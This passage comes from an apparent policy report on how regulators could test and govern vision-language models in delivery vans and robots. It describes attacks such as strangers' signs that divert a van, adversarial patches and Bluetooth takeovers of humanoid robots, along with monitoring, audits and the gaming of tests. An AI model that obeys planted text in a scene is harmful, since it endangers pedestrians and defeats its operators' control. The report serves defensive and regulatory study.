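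The technical service can therefore be 95% confident that the van fails in at most about 1% of such trials. A stricter limit requires many more trials, as the table shows. The times in the table are based on five minutes per trial.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |

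Italy allows two days for repeating tests on a vehicle, which would be enough only for the loosest of these limits. The trial counts also apply only if the van obeys none of the signs. If it obeys one, the technical service needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support a limit of 1 in 100.

The trials must also be independent. If the technical service ran 30 scenes ten times each, and a van always reacted to a given scene in the same way, the 300 trials would give only 30 independent results. The service could then rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

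A larger problem is that the calculation averages over the tested conditions, while an attacker can choose the worst ones. Suppose the van always fails for 0.2% of combinations of wording, angle and light, and never fails otherwise. A test of 300 randomly chosen combinations would miss the weakness about 55% of the time, since 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55. A failure rate of 0.2% might be acceptable for an accidental hazard, but an attacker who found one of the bad combinations could use it every time.

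Manufacturers could also prepare for the test. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a vehicle to recognise standard test dummies without making it equally good at recognising real pedestrians in different clothes. To prevent this in tests that use signs, an authority would have to keep some of its signs secret and replace them regularly. Two authorities with different secret signs might then reach different verdicts on the same van, which is awkward when each must accept the other's approvals.

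For some image classifiers, engineers can calculate a guarantee instead of relying on a sample of attacks. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe a method called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. With high probability, no change to the image smaller than a radius *R* can alter that answer:

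*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16.

That is a very small change. If each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The method suits faint changes spread over a whole image, but a sign or a patch changes thousands of pixels completely. It also applies to classifiers that choose from a list of labels, whereas the van's vision-language model (VLM) writes free-form answers.

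### An audit with access to the model

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a security audit for the AI components of vehicles. The auditor would check the model's design, including how its developers used data and why they chose particular defences. The auditor would then attack the model within the whole system to test whether the defences work.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues want the auditor to have full access to the model's internals. Most attackers would not have this access, but it lets the auditor imitate the most capable attacker. To protect trade secrets, an independent and trustworthy third party would carry out the audit confidentially.

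An authority could find it difficult to get access to the grocery van's VLM, because the model belongs to another company and the van's manufacturer may only be able to send it questions. One solution would be to approve the driving system separately from the vehicle. The UK and VCA discussed this in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could then audit the supplier directly and wouldn't have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. The UK and VCA also saw disadvantages, including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that companies would withhold information.

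The proposed audit has no pass mark. Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how much an attacker in such a test should be able to change. A complete search for weaknesses is possible in principle but takes too long in practice, so auditors would have to weigh the running time against the chance of finding a weakness, and record their reasons. They would look for attacks that cause any error and for attacks that cause a particular one, such as a turn into a pedestrian square.

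The proposal does offer a way to decide which attacks deserve attention, by grading the evidence for each on four levels:

1. The attack works on a type of model that vehicles use, but in an unrelated task such as recognising faces.
2. It works in a driving task such as classifying traffic signs.
3. It works in a vehicle or on a similar test bed.
4. It has affected a vehicle on the road.

On this scale, the notes that Samarakoon and colleagues photographed on a worktable are roughly at level 2, and the signs that Burbano and colleagues tested with a small robotic car are roughly at level 3. An authority could require physical tests for attacks at level 3 or 4 and a written assessment for the rest. But a low level doesn't prove that the risk is low, because an attack can appear on the road before anyone has studied it.

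### Testing the safeguard instead of the model

An authority could avoid part of the statistical problem by assuming that a sign will sometimes fool the model and testing what happens next. If the manufacturer says a separate component keeps the van on its approved route, the technical service could send that component a false plan to turn into the square and check that the van does not turn. It could test the emergency brakes similarly, by commanding the van to drive towards a dummy.

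This test resembles the one with a forged software update. The route check can be ordinary software, which engineers can read and test at its limits, and its result doesn't depend on the wording of a sign. A manufacturer would make this kind of test possible by following the advice of Liu, Guo and colleagues to limit how text in a scene can affect the robot.

However, the safeguard must have its own source of information. If it uses the robot's camera and model to decide whether the turn is allowed, the sign may cause errors in both the robot and the safeguard. A route check also would not detect a wrong action that stays within the limits, such as handing the groceries to the wrong customer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) often produces no written plan to check, but a separate controller can still limit the robot's speed, force and reach.

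### The safety case in UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) on automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. R185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month.

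Its counterpart under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company Autocrypt. A country that cannot put the text into national law should explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the US will not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 for voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing.

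According to Sidley, the January 2026 draft of the global regulation requires the manufacturer to define where and when the system may drive, including road types, weather and lighting. The manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and submit a safety case showing that no unreasonable risk remains. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report safety-relevant events, and the vehicle must store data for investigators.

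The draft requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver but gives no numerical threshold. One of its requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

A safety case for the van could include the claim that a sign put up by a stranger creates no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer might argue that the VLM follows such a sign in 1% of cases and that the route check fails to stop 1 wrong turn in 1,000, which gives one wrong turn in 100,000 encounters. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If the route check depends on the same camera, it may fail in the same cases as the VLM, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. A safety case requires the manufacturer to set out this reasoning, so a reviewer can find the weak step.

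But the manufacturer writes the case and might leave attackers out. Autocrypt reports that the new rules treat cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life and remain consistent with R155 and R156. The summaries by Sidley, NHTSA and GlobalAutoRegs mention no specific requirement about misleading signs or other deliberate deception of sensors. R185 therefore appears to leave attacks mainly to R155, whose list of threats covers sensor deception poorly.

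Still, an authority could use R185's general duties. A competent human driver would probably not follow a handwritten sign into a square full of pedestrians, so a van that did would fall short of the standard of a competent driver, whether the sign was a prank, an attack or a mistake.

Whether a sign counts as a reportable event depends on the wording of the reporting guidance. An earlier version listed "Safety-relevant ECU compromised", which would exclude a sign because nobody has compromised a control unit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed change would require reports of any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant unit, in line with R155 where it applies. A sign might then count, but only if the manufacturer regards it as a cybersecurity threat to the unit that runs the model.

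Authorities will also need clearer instructions for checking compliance. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no provisions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). They could use the amendments to state whether a safety case must consider deliberate deception.

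### Between the safety team and the security team

Traditional vehicle safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, whereas ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera that fails to show a sign clearly when the sun is low. Engineers look for such conditions, estimate the risk they create, and improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They must also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of.

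ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It includes guidance on how to choose training data, test a model and monitor its performance after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

Because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, a safety engineer who uses it will ask how often a confusing sign appears by chance. The chance of the wrong words appearing at the wrong junction might be so low that the engineer accepts the risk, and the security team may not examine it either.

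Professional habits widen this gap. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that many AI engineers see adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, more as a performance problem than a security problem. The researchers also report that conventional security flaws seem more common in practice, so a security team with limited time has some reason to work on those first.

One remedy is to write a requirement that applies whatever the cause, for example that no text in the scene may take the van off its approved route. The safety team could collect confusing signs from real streets, and the security team could look for the wording and position most likely to divert the van. During its audit, an authority could ask who is responsible for this requirement and reject the answer if each team names the other.

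### What the UN group on AI has drafted

In March 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a WP.29 group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), manufacturers were presenting vehicles that used AI for safety-critical functions, but authorities and technical services lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The proposal added that general AI laws might not suit the car industry.

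An auditor can trace a requirement in conventional software to the code that implements it and then to the test that checks the code. For a trained model, the auditor has to judge the training data, training process and test results instead, and needs an agreed idea of what is good enough.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had drafted a catalogue of 23 risks by April 2026, arranged by stage of development and use. For each risk, the catalogue listed relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks. The risks in a May draft included models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, lack of robustness, manipulated training data, too few test conditions, and performance that declines as the world changes. Misleading signs could fit under lack of robustness, but the published summaries don't mention them.

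The catalogue gives auditors questions to ask but sets no required level of performance. The group has also scaled back its plans, from guidance on best practice in the 2025 proposal to a reference document with guiding questions and answers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group*. When WP.29 discussed the revision in March 2026, Sweden said that regulators would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI. The document was unfinished in June, so WP.29 gave the group another year. In July, its chairs supported reorganising the draft to fix structural weaknesses, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

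In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Auditors would examine how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. The Netherlands sees it as an advantage that authorities would not need AI tests for each product. This approach would be quick to introduce because authorities already audit management systems. However, authorities would rely entirely on the manufacturer's own tests of resistance to deliberate deception.

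Japan raised a different problem in the same month. Some driving systems use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions, much as a VLA does in a robot. Japan noted that such systems are difficult to inspect, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. It has proposed identifying the problems first and then considering special requirements.

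### Testing again after an update

A good result in 300 trials doesn't carry over to a new version of the van's model. The technical service could begin by running the old and new versions through the same scenes. If the new version followed a sign that the old one ignored, that would show it was less resistant in that scene. The service would then need fresh scenes, because the developer may have trained the new version on the original ones.

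Changes outside the model can affect a robot's resistance to attack as much as retraining can. In the study by Samarakoon and colleagues, adding one instruction made the notes much less successful, so deleting such an instruction could make a robot vulnerable again. The rules should therefore require new tests after changes to the model's standing instructions, the cameras or any safeguards, as well as after retraining.

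A computer can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, which makes frequent testing practical. But a simulated sign may not affect the model the way a printed one in the rain would. Under an amendment proposed just before the June vote, manufacturers would have to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A technical service could check the simulation by repeating a small sample of the trials with real signs.

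Repeated testing makes it more likely that a weak model will pass by chance. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a manufacturer submits 12 slightly different versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. An authority should therefore ask to see every attempt, including the failed ones.

Testing every update before release would also leave vehicles exposed to a dangerous weakness while they wait for the update that corrects it. The Dutch proposal would avoid this delay, since manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. A compromise would be to let the manufacturer release urgent updates after its own documented tests, provided the authority can check them afterwards. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, EU law already lets the Commission and national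 authorities retest vehicles on the market. They could take a van from ordinary production and test it with signs that the manufacturer has never seen.

### What monitoring in use could detect

Once hundreds of vans are on the road, their records can reveal weaknesses that the tests didn't cover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission told regulators in October 2026 about research based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which examined warning measures for automated vehicles. The best measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

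Such measures could detect a sign that makes a van drive too close to other vehicles, but would miss one that sends it down the wrong street while it drives normally. To detect the second kind, the manufacturer would have to look for clusters of unexplained departures from the planned route.

Suppose vans leave their route for ordinary reasons once in every 1,000 passes through a junction, and 100 vans pass through one junction in a day. The chance of five or more departures there on the same day is less than one in ten million. A manufacturer that checked 10,000 such junctions daily would see such a cluster by chance only about once in four years. Roadworks would also cause clusters, so a person would still have to look at the camera images.

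This method needs a large fleet and a sign that stays in place. A company with ten vans would rarely see a cluster, and someone who holds up a sign for a minute may affect only one vehicle. Monitoring also helps only after at least one van has obeyed the sign. That may be tolerable if the usual result is a late delivery, but if the first failure could injure someone, the authority needs evidence, before the vehicle goes on sale, that a safeguard works.

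## Which rules already apply to robots, and do they cover these attacks?

Robot security is in a similar position to car security between 2010 and 2015. Researchers have taken control of commercial robots through their software and published the results, and manufacturers have responded unevenly. The law is further ahead than it was for cars, because the EU had passed laws on machinery, AI and digital products before the first major attack on a commercial humanoid became public. These laws cover unauthorized access fairly well. Only the AI Act mentions inputs designed to deceive a model, and since July 2026 that provision no longer applies directly to machinery.

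### Researchers take over commercial robots

In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented a public database of robot flaws, hoping it would make manufacturers more willing to fix them. An early vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*, describes a flaw that let attackers with little skill remotely take control of two models of mobile industrial robot. The manufacturer, MiR, said three other models might have the same flaw.

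IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of two humanoid and two robot dog models made by the Chinese company Unitree. An infected robot could also infect others nearby. Like Fiat Chrysler, Unitree knew of its flaw months before the public did. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. The researchers published their findings on 20 September, and nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

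In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a new way to take control of a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid over Bluetooth without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates the severity as high and lists software versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Laflamme tested whether one G1 could spread the attack to another, but only with two robots in one room. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree models were affected.

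Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 40 kg, and tamper with its AI models. A safeguard that limits what a misled model can do can therefore fail if an attacker compromises the computer it runs on.

Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward. On 1 September it released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). By comparison, GM took nearly five years to fix the Impala.

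Other manufacturers' responses have varied just as much:

- Universal Robots published its own advisory, *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface*, about a flaw in its industrial arms with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It worked with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and thanked the researcher who found the flaw. Software from version 5.25.1 onwards is not affected.
- Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. Spanish researchers found three serious flaws, one of which let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network steer it without logging in. NIST's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the US government's record for another of the three, dates from 27 July. INCIBE's advisory lists no solution, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.
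- SharkNinja fixed a flaw in July 2026 that let one robot vacuum send commands to others. It made the change on its servers, so owners did not have to install anything. The researcher had tested the flaw on two vacuums of his own, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 others that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature.

In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, released a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 describe flaws that attackers could use over a network without logging in or getting the user to do anything. The group confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. It judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety. These figures depend on what researchers chose to examine,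 and some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

In the Universal Robots and Ghost Robotics cases, public agencies helped coordinate disclosure or published warnings. None of these accounts mentions a recall like the one NHTSA requested for the Jeep.

### The Machinery Regulation

Most robots in EU factories, warehouses and hospitals legally count as machinery, which broadly means an assembly of linked parts that a motor moves. From 20 January 2027, they must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The date comes from Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a compliance guide for buyers.

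The regulation excludes vehicles that already need type approval but not machinery mounted on them, so it would cover an arm that unloads parcels from a delivery van even if R155 did not. It also excludes household appliances that come under certain other EU product laws, and machines specially designed for military or police use. An ordinary commercial robot dog is probably still covered if a police force buys it, because it was not designed specially for police work.

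Annex III contains the health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9 requires protection against corruption of safety-relevant software and data, which fits break-ins like those on the G1. Section 1.2.1 is broader and requires control systems, where appropriate to the risks, to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation.

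This section doesn't mention images or signs, but it fits them better than most of R155's Annex 5 does. It applies whenever someone could foreseeably create a hazard on purpose, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by arguing that a printed sign is not a cyber threat. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to consider the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments to avoid liability. That would include the published experiments with signs and patches.

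However, section 1.2.1 applies only if there is a hazard. It should apply if a sign makes a storeroom robot swing its arm towards a worker, but probably not if the sign only makes the robot put a box on the wrong shelf, although the owner may lose money. R155 is wider in this respect because it protects a vehicle's functions as well as the people around it.

For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own product, declares that it complies and applies the CE mark. Machinery in the categories listed in Part A of Annex I must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. For categories in Part B, the manufacturer can assess the product itself if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply.

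Part A includes systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of self-evolving systems as the decisive point for industrial AI. A manufacturer could argue that a VLM does not evolve if its training ended before sale, or that it performs no safety function because a separate sensor stops the arm when people are near. Either argument might let the manufacturer sell a robot without an outside check of the VLM on which its every movement depends.

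The European Commission can add a category of machines to Part A if they present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Walking humanoids seem to meet both of these further conditions. The Commission must consider accidents and serious near misses when judging the risk. EU countries have to supply this information only every five years, most recently by July 2025, but a country concerned about a category can ask for an assessment at any time.

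The regulation pays less attention to updates than R155 does. It treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it affects safety, and it requires certain further protective measures. A planned update to the robot's model is therefore not a substantial modification, even if the new version is more likely to obey a stranger's sign.

### The AI Act after July 2026

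Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing the attacks in the published experiments. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against attacks on weaknesses specific to AI, and it names adversarial examples. An adversarial patch clearly qualifies, and a misleading sign probably does too, since it is meant to make the model reach a wrong decision. Objects rearranged into a trap are harder to classify, because nothing about them deceives the model.

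Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The AI in a product such as a robot is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law on that product requires an independent assessment. A VLM that plans tasks for an ordinary storeroom robot arm could fall outside this definition for the same reasons it might avoid a notified body.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products covered by Section B, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious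 incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change and estimated that avoiding a second assessment would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Eurogip, a French occupational safety body, also expects manufacturers to avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. But KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice.

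The Commission's wording of the new requirements will now determine whether EU machinery law names adversarial examples. The Commission can't easily leave the subject out, because the Digital Omnibus requires protection "consistent with" the AI Act and describes attacks by third parties as one of the risks the AI Act addresses. But it could use a general phrase about robustness, which would give a notified body less to enforce. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, will each have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more.

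Until the new requirements apply, machinery will have no detailed rules on AI. If the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, this gap will last more than 18 months from January 2027. Section 1.2.1 will apply throughout, so manufacturers will still have to consider malicious acts, but they will have no list of AI-specific attacks.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. A hospital's surgical robot could therefore come directly under Article 15 from August 2028, while the robot that delivers medicines to its wards would come under the Machinery Regulation. The delivery robot is more exposed to signs put up by strangers because it travels through public corridors.

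The AI Act is also more lenient towards older products than R155. If the first unit of a high-risk AI system is on the market before the rules apply, the manufacturer can normally keep selling the same type without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Under R155, existing vehicle types in the EU had a deadline to comply. The Commission has not yet decided how its new machinery requirements will apply to robots already on sale.

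### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, which includes almost every modern robot. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Type-approved cars are exempt because they have their own rules. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, and robots as a group are not on the lists of products that need stricter assessment.

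The act would have covered the flaws in the Unitree robots. It requires manufacturers to protect their products against unauthorised access, provide security updates and have a policy for handling reports from researchers. Ignoring such reports for two months, as Unitree did in 2025, would be hard to defend. Manufacturers must normally provide support for at least five years. Responsibility lasts longer under R155, until the last vehicle is off the road, but a fixed minimum is easier to enforce.

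Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. R155 sets no comparable deadline. The 24-hour reporting duty does not cover flaws that only researchers have demonstrated, so Laflamme's work alone would not have required a report.

The act's security requirements do not mention adversarial examples. The act defines a cyber threat broadly, as any event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people, so a misleading sign arguably qualifies. The specific requirements fit such attacks less well because, much like Annex 5 of R155, they concern access, encryption, updates and data.

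Under the act, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, if the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this requirement relevant. Researchers have shown that several VLMs obey written signs and that existing defences are imperfect. If an authority applied the requirement literally and counted each such weakness, a manufacturer might be unable to sell any robot whose VLM reads text. An authority would more likely accept a robot whose manufacturer had reduced the risk, but the act sets no acceptable failure rate.

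According to the European Union, high-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers that part. This avoids duplicate work, but a company might try to address adversarial examples with evidence about passwords and encryption, so the assessor should check that the declaration covers deceptive inputs.

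### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

Standards tell manufacturers how to meet general legal duties. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. It applies to robots in industrial settings, so it is of limited help to the maker of a humanoid that also works in shops or homes.

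The guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique examined five planned ISO texts relevant to humanoids and other walking robots and found that none had been published. ISO 25785-1, the most relevant to a humanoid walking through a factory, had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was in its final approval stage. According to the guide, the appropriate standard depends on what a robot does, so the same humanoid may need to meet one standard on a production line and another in a hotel.

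The delay leaves manufacturers without an agreed method just as the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. Carmakers had one in ISO/SAE 21434. To help fill the gap, the Digital Omnibus lets manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until suitable machinery standards exist.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, such as falls and collisions, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

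### The US listing of foreign-made robots

The most forceful American response restricts robots according to where they are produced. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that use radio, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed devices can't get the authorisation they generally need for sale in the United States. The official notice cites the risk that someone could use such robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely (FCC, 2026).

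The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, according to the agency's fact sheet. A device must meet several conditions at once, including the ability to move or navigate on land, according to CAICT's *United States* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rule. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) lists other conditions on weight, sensors, software and data connection. To count as American-made, a robot needs 65% of its components by cost to be domestic.

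The restriction depends on where and how a robot is produced, not on the manufacturer's nationality, so it also affects American companies that build their robots abroad (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) states that the rule names no country but is widely understood to target China.

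Some evidence supports the concern. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1 continually sent status and sensor data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. But the listing is a poor substitute for a security test, because it depends on whether a robot is foreign and not on how well it resists attacks. An American robot that obeyed any sign in front of it would not be listed.

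The Department of War can exempt a robot or class of robots that it judges safe enough, a process that takes four to eight weeks according to Le Fil Robotique. The process could include security testing, but the listing does not require a test of how the robot responds to deceptive images.

Companies may still sell and use models that already had authorisation. The FCC will let manufacturers provide security updates for these models until 2029, according to *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026). If the FCC does not extend that date, robots could remain in use without fixes for newly discovered flaws.

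Robotics companies disagree about the listing. In an August 2026 survey of 14 firms by the Boston organisation MassRobotics, six considered it beneficial and six harmful (43% each), according to Le Fil Robotique. Opinions depended mostly on where a company manufactures its products.

### China and a comparison with R155

China has a security standard for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* (2026), by the security firm VicOne, lists it among the requirements the firm helps customers meet. The standard is recommended, as the prefix GB/T indicates, while China's vehicle standard, GB 44495-2024, is mandatory.

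The table compares R155 with the European and American rules and the main industrial standard.

| Rule | Robots covered | Who checks | When it applies | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155 | Only those that are road vehicles | An approval authority audits the company and tests a vehicle | In the EU, July 2022 for new types and July 2024 for existing types | Mentions manipulated sensor information, but not signs or patches |
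| Machinery Regulation | Most robots sold for work | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for some AI with safety functions | 20 January 2027 | Not named, but control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious acts |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Machinery with high-risk AI | As for other machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Not yet written, but must reflect Article 15 |
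| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in other products, such as medical robots | Depends on the law for the product | 2 August 2028 | Names adversarial examples |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nearly all robots that can connect to a device or network | Usually the manufacturer | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Not named |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | No compulsory check under the standard itself | Published in 2025 | Covers cybersecurity where it affects safety |
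| FCC listing | New foreign-made mobile robots that meet its conditions | The FCC, with exemptions from the Department of War | 28 July 2026 | Not named |

R155 has the strictest checks in the table, because every manufacturer must pass an outside audit before it can sell a vehicle. The AI Act describes the attacks better but leaves out many robots. If a company makes robot arms for storerooms, it may in practice be the only one that checks whether they obey signs put up by strangers, unless an authority inspects the product after it goes on sale.

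### Will robots need as long as cars?

The EU began requiring R155 approval for existing car types 14 years and 2 months after the Impala paper. An equivalent count for robots depends heavily on the starting date. The table uses the Robot Vulnerability Database of December 2019 and the attack on Unitree's humanoids in September 2025 as starting points.

| Rule takes effect | From the database | From the attack on humanoids |
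|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (January 2027) | 7 years 1 month | 1 year 4 months |
| Most of the Cyber Resilience Act (December 2027) | 8 years | 2 years 3 months |
| AI requirements for machinery (August 2028) | 8 years 8 months | 2 years 11 months |

All these intervals are shorter than the one for cars, but they do not measure how quickly legislators reacted to attacks on robots, because the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023 and the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, before the attack on the humanoids. The interval looks longer for deceptive images, since the altered stop signs date from 2018, ten years before the AI requirements for machinery must apply.

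Progress will probably be faster with robots. The basic laws already exist, so the Commission can add AI requirements to one of them without starting again. Regulators can also copy R155's risk assessments and company audits, which the car industry has already tried. Many robots receive software over the internet, so repairs are quicker than they were for the Impala.

Flaws may also be found sooner. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's security researchers reported in December 2026 that the company's Claude models had found 11 of 21 known software bugs without hints, and new bugs in widely used programs. Similar tools could help manufacturers examine their robots before sale, although attackers can use them too.

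Other differences could slow the regulation of robots. Cars are fairly similar to one another, whereas a robot may be a fixed arm, a vacuum cleaner or a walking humanoid, and different laws can apply to each. Without a counterpart to the 1958 Agreement, a robot manufacturer may have to satisfy the EU, the United States and China separately.

Industry may also resist binding rules. Peggy Johnson, the head of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked US policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards, according to Le Fil Robotique. A regulator willing to impose binding rules would still have to decide how often a robot may obey a misleading sign, which vehicle regulators have not settled.

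If rules for robots took as long as those for cars, they would arrive in February 2034 counting from the database, or in November 2039 counting from the attack on humanoids. Both dates rest on a single precedent, so neither is a forecast. The car timeline depended on a well-publicised hack, a recall and a treaty from 1958, and one case can't show how much each mattered. A serious accident involving a hacked robot could speed up new rules, and a dispute between the main markets could delay them for years.
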